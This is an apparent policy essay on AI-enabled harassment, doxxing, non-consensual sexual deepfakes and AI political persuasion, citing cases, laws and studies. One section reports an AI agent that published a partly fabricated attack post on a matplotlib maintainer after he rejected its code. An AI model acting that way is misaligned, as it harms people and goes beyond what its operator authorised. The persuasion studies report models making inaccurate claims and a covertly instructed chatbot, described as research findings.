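The Colorado courts had asked whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that this wasn't enough and threw out the conviction. Prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning the speaker was aware that others could take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the reasonable-person test would make people keep quiet about harmless things for fear of prison.

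Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that Colorado had prosecuted Counterman for stalking, so the rules on threats weren't really at issue. Her point applies to the fifty messages about the girl's ears, which do harm through repetition even if none of them contains a threat.

A model should still use the reasonable-person test when deciding whether to draft a message. Kagan was worried about sending people to prison, whereas a user whose ambiguous text the model won't write can type it himself. Recklessness is a better test when a company is deciding whether to report someone to the police. If the model tells a user that his draft reads like a death threat and he sends it anyway, the chat log is good evidence that he was reckless.

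凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today reporting, describes how OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had written to ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. An officer who read two months of his messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than venting. Meanwhile, he was contacting the woman from phone numbers he generated with various apps. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation with no prison time.

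The police had only the man's side of the conversation, so the case doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped him. OpenAI's review of his account may have protected the woman more than any refusal could have, because he didn't need a model to write threats.

### What a model can add

A model can help a harasser produce more messages, tailor them to the target, keep going for longer, find new ways around blocking, and compile personal data from many places. Most of the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from individual cases, which can't show how often any of this happens.

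A lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how AI can help a harasser produce more material and tailor it to the victim. The plaintiff, an anonymous Californian woman, alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce "dozens of defamatory, pseudo-psychological reports" about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. Harassers could always spread rumours, but few could write a convincing clinical report about their victim, let alone dozens. Since the reports went to other people, a rule against unwanted messages to the victim wouldn't have covered them, though libel law might.

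A stalking victim alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI received at least three warnings about her ex-partner, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. She also alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" and blocked his account, and that an employee then restored it. If that is true, the system reacted to weapons while he was stalking someone. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including assault with a deadly weapon, according to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing the following month, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The order didn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

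Harassers also combine methods. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) reports federal charges against a man accused of a months-long campaign that used fake social media accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images.

Blocking works best when the target can recognise a harasser who returns under a new account. Counterman opened his new accounts by hand, and Whalen could probably tell from the messages who had sent them. A model can give each account its own vocabulary, spelling mistakes and grievance, so that neither the target nor the platform connects the accounts.

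Journalists have measured only one part of this list, personal data, and only roughly. Doxxing means publishing private details about someone, such as a home address, without consent. In late 2025, Grok appeared to give X users the address of Dave Portnoy, the founder of Barstool Sports, after he posted a picture of his front lawn (Wilkins, *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*). Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, found that the chatbot would do the same to people who weren't famous, with very little prompting. Given 33 names, it returned ten correct current home addresses and seven outdated ones, according to Business Today (2025). Outdated addresses can be dangerous too, because they could send someone who means harm to a stranger's house.

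Other chatbots did better in a test by the privacy group EPIC. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, at least at first, when asked "can you provide me with someone's home address?" But the question named nobody, so the refusals are little evidence of how the models would respond to a real name.

Data brokers already sell many of these addresses, so a chatbot that supplies them helps a harasser less than it might seem to, but it still helps. Someone searching by hand has to find the right site, perhaps pay it, and work out which of several people with the same name he wants. These steps are easy for a private detective but might deter a man who has just lost an argument online.

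### An AI agent's attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires that a human who understands the code be involved. He described the agent's response in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The AI Incident Database has reprinted some of the posts.

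The agent searched his past work and looked for personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and it invented some of the details. Its activity records show that it published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night, which few people could sustain.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement that the AI Incident Database also reproduces. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. The agent's standing instructions, written in plain English, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included both "Don't stand down" and a direction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator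 directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Nobody can check the operator's story, so these odds are an informed guess.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog rather than his. This is the victim's casual count, but it suggests that the attack was persuasive. He worried that one person with a hundred agents could do the same to thousands of people. He was unusually well prepared, since he understood such agents and had already gotten data brokers to remove his details.

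If a human programmer had written the post, most people would have called it unfair and moved on. It was speech about Shambaugh, on a subject other programmers cared about, and Volokh's approach would protect all of it except perhaps the false statements of fact. But a human attacker has to spend an evening writing and risks his own reputation, whereas possibly nobody had cared enough to write this post, and nobody put their name to it.

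An AI company would also have had trouble stopping it. The operator ran the agent on models from several providers and switched between them, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The kind of account review that caught the man in Florida depends on one company having most of the conversation.

### Testing a simple rule

A company might try a rule that allows insults but prohibits targeting, scale and private data. This produces sensible results for the five requests, allowing the roast and the insult about the coworker and prohibiting the other three, but its terms need careful definitions.

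"Targeting" should mean preparing abuse for delivery to someone who doesn't want it. If it meant naming a person, the rule would forbid restaurant reviews and most political columns. Under the first definition, the attack on Shambaugh wasn't targeting, and a company that wanted to forbid it would have to base the ban on the invented details. "Scale" can't just mean a large number of messages, because fifty residents may each want help with an angry letter to the council. A model should help all of them, but it shouldn't help one resident pose as fifty.

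One objection is that a single message can do terrible harm. Someone can tell a suicidal classmate to go through with it without sending a second message, using fake accounts or knowing an address. The rule can handle this if any one of its three conditions is enough for a refusal, because the message is abuse meant for an unwilling person. A user can avoid the rule by hiding where the message is going, but if he wants an ordinary insult, he could have written it himself. However, a model should refuse a user who supplies a woman's diagnosis or the name of her dead child and asks for the line that would hurt her most, even if he never mentions sending it, because the model's skill at tailoring could make the line more hurtful than one he could write.

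Another objection is that criticism of powerful people also targets individuals, and is often meant to make them uncomfortable. Colorado's Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 2022, when it struck down part of the state's harassment law because the phrase "intended to harass" covered too much. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the court observed that people often have legitimate reasons to keep annoying or alarming others, such as to get a response. Volokh likewise argues that unwanted messages to officials and candidates may deserve protection. Democracies need voters who write to the mayor's office every week, even very rudely, and a model should be willing to help with the letters. It should still refuse to write a threat or find the mayor's house. Critics of the mayor, like critics of Portnoy, can say whatever they like without a home address.

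Deciding who counts as powerful is harder. The agent's post portrayed Shambaugh as a gatekeeper defending his "little fiefdom", and he did have some control over widely used software, though he was an unpaid volunteer. Harassers often believe that their targets are powerful and deserve what they get, so a company would be unwise to have its model judge who is important enough to abuse. The exception for unwanted messages should cover only people who hold or seek public office, and only at their official addresses. People can still criticise everyone else just as harshly in public.

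## Sexual and deceptive synthetic images

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks a model to remove her clothes. The resulting picture gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything, so Scanlon's defence of expression doesn't apply to it. It also isn't a set of instructions like a nerve-agent protocol, which harms nobody until someone follows it. The model returns a finished picture, which the man only has to send round the office.

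The model gives him some operational uplift, since faking a convincing nude used to take an evening and some skill with Photoshop. But the case for refusing doesn't depend on uplift, because a company whose app makes the image has made a sexual picture of the colleague without her permission, even if ten other apps would do the same.

### Four fake pictures

Fake pictures differ in what makes them harmful, and therefore in what would make them acceptable.

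| Picture | What the harm depends on | Would an "AI-generated" label help? |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon of the prime minister as a baby | Nothing beyond offence | No need for one |
| A realistic fake of the prime minister taking a bribe, presented as news | Deception | Yes, if viewers see it |
| A realistic nude of the colleague | Her lack of consent | No |
| A sexual picture of a child | The content alone | No |

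The prime minister hasn't consented to the cartoon, but few people think politicians should be able to veto cartoons. The cartoon expresses an opinion of him that readers can share or dismiss.

The fake image of a bribe does harm by making people believe something false. Scanlon's later doubts about protecting deceptive advertising apply here. People treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, so a forger corrupts the evidence they need to make up their own minds.

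Labeling the nude as fake does little for the colleague, because people can still pass it round and she still has to sit in meetings with them. It is harder to say what is wrong if the man keeps the picture to himself and she never finds out. Nobody would punish him for imagining her naked, or for a bad pencil sketch. One answer is that he is like a man who hides a camera in a changing room and wrongs the women he films even if he never shows anyone. A more practical answer is that a realistic file can leak, or he can send it in a moment of anger. A company can't tell which users will keep such pictures private, so this risk is reason enough for it to refuse to make them.

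Children can't consent, so no permission or label makes a sexual picture of a child acceptable. If the picture uses a real child's face, that child is a victim in the same way as the colleague. The reasons for banning pictures of invented children are different. Offenders can use them to persuade real children that sex with adults is normal, and police searching for abused children may lose time looking for children who don't exist.

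### The Grok image episode

On December 29, 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok. Users could reply to a stranger's picture with a prompt, and the results often appeared publicly on X. SpaceDaily quotes "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as examples of these prompts.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 9. Using an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about three million sexualised images in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts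 the rate at 190 a minute. The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

With a sample that large, the sampling error on the 65% is less than a percentage point. The definition matters much more, because the CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Many of the three million were therefore bikini pictures rather than nudes, and the figure doesn't show how many of the people in them were real or had agreed.

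The estimate for children is less precise, though even the lowest plausible number is appalling for 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who looked like children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and each person's age was a guess. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That goes further than the data, because 23,000 is a middle estimate and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition.

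The research group AI Forensics studied a different sample, 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from around the same time. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people in images on January 14, according to The Independent. The first change was a strange response because it did not address the lack of consent from the women pictured. X applied some of the later limits only where such images are illegal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, and Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still generated undressed images of people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation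 that found explicit fakes still on the Grok platform.

Several countries banned Grok, and India sent X a formal notice. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. It later narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content to move faster (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December 2026.

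Vergnolle, who has studied X's legal duties in that case, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

xAI could have let Grok write any bigoted essay users asked for and still blocked edits that undress real people, because the two rules are independent. The episode therefore doesn't prove that a company that allows offensive text will end up with a model that makes sexual images of real people. xAI also combined image editing with a public social network, so its mistakes spread faster than they would have in a private chat.

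A lawsuit does suggest one way that permissiveness about sexual fiction can carry over to images of real people. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI in July 2026 over fakes of her, including a video in which someone appears to drug her with chloroform before a sexual assault. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, says her lawyers found instructions telling Grok that there were no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. That rule is defensible for a novelist's invented characters. The chloroform video was also fiction in the sense that its events never happened, but Asato is a real person. A company that is lenient about sexual fiction therefore has to specify that this leniency doesn't extend to real people placed in fictional scenes.

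### American law on images

American courts have had to separate images that record or use a real child from images that don't. In 1982 the Supreme Court let states ban child pornography even when it isn't legally obscene, largely because making it requires someone to abuse a child. Congress then banned images that only appeared to show children, and the Court struck that ban down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a wholly computer-generated image records no crime and that making it creates no victims. The government argued that such images might encourage paedophiles, but Kennedy replied, following the reasoning of *Brandenburg*, that a tendency to encourage crime isn't enough to justify a ban.

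The decision didn't cover "morphed" images, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child to make it sexual. Kennedy noted that these images involve the interests of real children, and several federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment doesn't protect them. A sexualized Grok edit of a schoolgirl's photograph would be a morphed image.

When the child in an image is invented, prosecutors rely mainly on a 2003 law against obscene images of minors, which doesn't require the minor to exist. In *United States v. Anderegg*, they charged a Wisconsin man with using an image generator to make thousands of such pictures. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, because a 1969 precedent protects the private possession of obscene material at home. He allowed the charges of producing them and sending them to a minor, and the government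 appealed the dismissal.

Some of the assumptions behind *Ashcroft* look weak today. Kennedy thought that if fakes became indistinguishable from real images, they would drive the real ones off the market, since few people would risk prison by abusing children when they could use a computer instead. Justice Clarence Thomas warned at the time that convincing fakes could make the laws against real abuse impossible to enforce. *Ashcroft* limits only governments, so a company can ban all sexual images of children without settling that argument, and it loses almost nothing of value by doing so.

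For images of adults, the main federal law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a fake that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from a real picture. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't punish someone who makes a fake but never publishes it or threatens to, and it doesn't ban the apps used to make fakes.

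Removal helps only after the victim has found the picture, and there may be many copies. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They reported that one in six women members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That broad phrase includes old search results for pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, had fakes of themselves live on the sites. Another 22 had pages in their names that linked to undressing apps, often next to an official portrait, so a visitor had both the photograph and the tool.

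### The European ban on undressing tools

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned tools that make realistic images, videos or audio of a person's intimate parts, or of a person in sexual activity, without that person's consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Act also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

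Almost any good image editor can undress someone, so a crude ban on tools with that ability would have banned image editing. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation of how they avoided this. A company breaks the rule in either of two cases:

- It sells a system intended to make such material.
- Its system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it, and the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to stop this.

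An app called something like "Undress Her" falls under the first. A general chatbot such as Grok would fall under the second if its safeguards were poor. Safeguards can include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, checking outputs and acting on complaints. The company has to block foreseeable workarounds as well as direct requests.

The ban also applies to people who use a system for this purpose, but the AI Act generally exempts purely personal use. A schoolboy who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law.

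| Rule | Whom it reaches | An important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish the image, platforms that host it | Making a fake and keeping it |
| Laws on child abuse images (US) | People who make, share or possess them | Private possession of invented images, at least in one court |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Platforms where the image spreads | Many one-to-one chatbots |
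| Digital Services Act (EU) | Platforms, with the strictest duties for the largest | No fixed deadline for removal |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Companies that supply the tool, professional users | Private users, partial nudity |

The British gap affected the Grok case directly. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could investigate X for letting the pictures spread but not the standalone Grok service for making them.

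The last gap in the table is that the European ban excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts show and there is no sexual activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover an ordinary "put her in a bikini" edit, one of the prompts that made Grok notorious. Banning swimwear would have affected clothes shops that let customers try things on virtually. But any company could be stricter than the law and refuse such edits of strangers' photographs, and SpaceXSI's ban on "undressing" real people seems to cover them.

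Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services, and that it will take comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online on the afternoon the ban began. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, was offline. Together, the ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. A first-day count can't show that the ban has failed, but it suggests that sites outside Europe won't leave voluntarily.

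Open models are the hardest part. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, argued before the law passed that developers who release a model openly and take reasonable precautions shouldn't be liable when someone else bypasses them. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, because a website can build an undressing service on one. Under the final recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how a company released its system, including whether it was open source. That seems fair to the developer, and it leaves a website that runs an undressing service fully liable.

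### What a classifier can't see

A woman who sells lingerie online and her former boyfriend could each upload the same photograph of her in a coat and ask a model to show her in lingerie. The two results could be identical, so a classifier that uses only the image cannot identify which one is abuse.

Deception is just as hard to see in an image. A detector may show that software made the photograph of the prime minister taking a bribe, but not whether he took one. A genuine photograph with a false caption can deceive people without any AI, and a picture brightened with AI may still be accurate.

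Unlike a safeguard on a social network, one inside the editing tool has the original photograph and the user's request as well as the result, so it can check whether the edit exposes more of the person's body. The European rule uses the same comparison, so it bans removing a coat to show a naked body but not changing the background of an existing nude. The check identifies the edits for which consent matters, but it doesn't establish whether the person consented.

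A company can then refuse all those edits unless it has good evidence that the person agreed. This will wrongly block some users, such as the woman with the lingerie business, but few people have a legitimate need to undress someone in a photograph, and she can hire a photographer. A tick box would be worthless as evidence, since the former boyfriend would tick it without having consent. For systems meant to make intimate images, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

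In February 2026, after xAI had announced restrictions on Grok, Reuters reporters found that it still made sexualised images of real people even when the reporters told it that the people hadn't consented. These requests were easier to judge than ones where consent is unknown, so the failure reflects either bad training or a decision not to refuse.

Social networks can also use hashes, digital fingerprints that let them recognise a known picture when someone uploads it again. This spares a victim from reporting every copy, but it doesn't catch new fakes, which an image generator can make every few seconds. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

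Provenance marks address the other problem, deception. They record that a picture came from an AI system, either in data attached to the file or in a pattern hidden among the pixels. European rules that began on August 2 require machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures and visible labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks. A screenshot usually loses the attached data, and heavy editing can damage a hidden pattern. Partly for this reason, the Commission's guidelines call for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Covington. A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine, because a forger can use an open model that never adds one.

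Even a mark that worked perfectly would not help the colleague. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said of intimate fakes that "being transparent about it" was "not nearly enough".

### Satire and art

Satirists worry about bans on fake images, and they have some reason to. American courts have long protected sexual mockery of public figures. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with *Hustler* magazine over a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have believed the ad. In July 2025 the cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a realistic fake video of President Trump naked in a desert. The video was plainly political satire, though Trump hadn't consented to it.

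Both new laws leave room for this kind of satire, though the European one perhaps by luck. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act exempts images that are a matter of public concern, which a satire of the president surely is. The European ban excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and in the *South Park* video the president's penis had eyes and talked. Without those features, the video might have broken the European rule.

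So the ban restricts satirists only slightly. They can still draw the president naked, describe him naked, or show him clothed in a realistic picture. They can't make a realistic nude, which is also what the former boyfriend wants. A ban that exempted every picture its maker called satire would protect no woman in politics, because the men who made the fakes of Asato after she criticised Elon Musk could say they were mocking a public figure. The duty to remove images within 48 hours is a bigger risk to satire, because a platform that has to decide quickly will find it safer to delete.

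Parody exceptions work better for deceptive images than for sexual ones because a label can remove most of the harm of deception, but the label must leave the joke intact. California passed a law in 2024 that exempted election parodies only if they carried a notice as large as the biggest text in the video. A federal judge blocked the law, noting that the notice would have filled the whole screen in one parody of Kamala Harris. Anthropic's rule on candidates is less demanding and prohibits synthetic media only when it isn't disclosed as synthetic. Anthropic's ban on fake intimate imagery has no parody exception. It also covers tools designed to make such imagery, which matters because a text-only model can still write the code for an undressing app.

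The satirists' complaint is much stronger against company rules that restrict more than sexual or deceptive images. SpaceXSI's ban on showing anyone in a "false light" could apply to a realistic picture of a minister asleep on a pile of money, even if the picture were labeled and every viewer got the joke.

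## Political and personal persuasion

A political consultant who asks a model for a persuasive text intends to use it on other people. Like a phishing email, the text is expressive content that may also give the consultant operational uplift. If the consultant wants to trick voters into staying home on election day, a more persuasive model gives more uplift.

Scanlon's appeal to the reader's own judgment is easy to accept as long as most readers of a bigoted essay remain unconvinced. It would be much harder to accept if a model could convince nine in ten readers of any view its user chose. A high success rate alone wouldn't refute the principle, since a good geometry teacher convinces almost the whole class without bypassing anyone's judgment. How models persuade people therefore matters as well as how often they succeed.

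### How far models move people

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message, which moved readers by about seven points.

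In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about ten points. Researchers usually find smaller effects for video advertisements.

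Neither study shows whether a model is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, again using a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
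| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost.

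Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In a comparison with expert canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p.

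### Whether listeners use their judgment

In the 2025 study, a model told to supply facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. The AI in the contest with experts also won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its lead over the coached debaters.

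This is partly reassuring for Scanlon, because people seem to respond to apparent reasons rather than to something like hypnosis. But many of those reasons were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

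In the contest with experts, listeners couldn't tell which persuaders made more false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Listeners may weigh each claim, or they may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If they only count claims, they use very little judgment, and Scanlon's argument is much weaker.

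Lying doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A company could therefore train its models to be more accurate without making honest users much less persuasive.

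The evidence on personal tailoring is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 900 people, who debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. The much larger 2025 study found that tailoring added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Its more precise estimate suggests that demographic data and stated opinions don't help a model much in arguments about policy. Neither study gave a model the kind of knowledge a person has about a sister or a neighbour.

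The petition experiments tested eight strategies for getting people to act. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. One of the better strategies was to help people plan when and how they would act, which respects their judgment because it helps them do something they already favour. Another was to get a small commitment and then ask for a larger one. This is harder to defend, because agreeing to something small isn't a reason to sign a petition.

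### Everyday use and lasting effects

The effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after more than a month. In the longest follow-up, five to ten months after the contest with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could still affect a vote, but one in the spring would probably have little effect by November.

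Researchers also paid people to take part in these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and let 3,160 Americans get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used a normal version, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

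The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero and about the same as the effect of a campaign advertisement. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by about one.

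Comparing the two effects directly exaggerates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If about 40% of that effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 study, it would still be four times as large as the secret campaign's effect.

The secret campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the secret group never saw it mentioned. People who had more conversations that mentioned it weren't more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants in the secret group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

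Other data suggest that persuasive conversations are rare in normal use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude and requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) also found that people mostly wanted information.

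These results are good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a population's politics by editing a chatbot's instructions. They are weaker evidence about a company that trained its model to persuade, or about a campaign that contacts voters itself. Such a campaign could text voters and have an AI answer their replies, without waiting for anyone to mention politics.

### What companies forbid

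Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic ability in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model needs special safeguards. It then left the problem to its usage policies, the Model Spec and its investigations of misuse. A few months later, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Developers that sign the code, including OpenAI, agree to assess their most advanced models for all four.

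The February 2025 Model Spec allowed general political persuasion, but Mowshowitz lists a ban on "the targeted manipulation of political views" among the rules no user could override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also promised not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation in any use of its models.

OpenAI's usage policy is stricter, because it bans campaigning and lobbying. Users may not work out which voter should receive which message, or produce individually tailored campaign messages even if a person checks each one. They also may not build public-facing campaign chatbots, which would hold the kind of conversation that was so effective in the experiments. The company says these limits give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed in October that the bans on campaign messages at scale and on political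 advertisements in ChatGPT continue.

Anthropic has become more lenient about political content. Until September 2025 it broadly prohibited content for campaigns and lobbying. It then narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. The current policy has no separate clause on voter targeting, though it restricts tracking people without their consent. Anthropic therefore probably allows a campaign to generate a different honest leaflet for each neighbourhood, which OpenAI forbids.

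Anthropic's rules on deception are very detailed. Users may not hide who is paying for political messages, invent supporters or run networks of supposedly independent websites. They also may not plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) counts creating campaign content as a legitimate request.

### Four features a rule could use

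A rule on persuasion could prohibit falsehood, hidden origin, personal targeting or scale. These four requests show what each would catch:

- A candidate wants an honest speech, which she will deliver herself.
- A man wants his widowed neighbour to sell him part of her garden. He knows she worries about being a burden to her children, and asks for a letter that plays on this fear. He will sign it, and every statement in it will be true.
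- A violent extremist group wants a pamphlet to recruit young men.
- A company that opposes a wind farm wants posts from a thousand invented local residents.

| | Falsehood | Hidden origin | Personal targeting | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's speech | No | No | No | One text, many listeners |
| Letter to the neighbour | No | No | Yes | No |
| Recruitment pamphlet | Possibly | No | Only by age and sex | Possibly |
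| Thousand fake accounts | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

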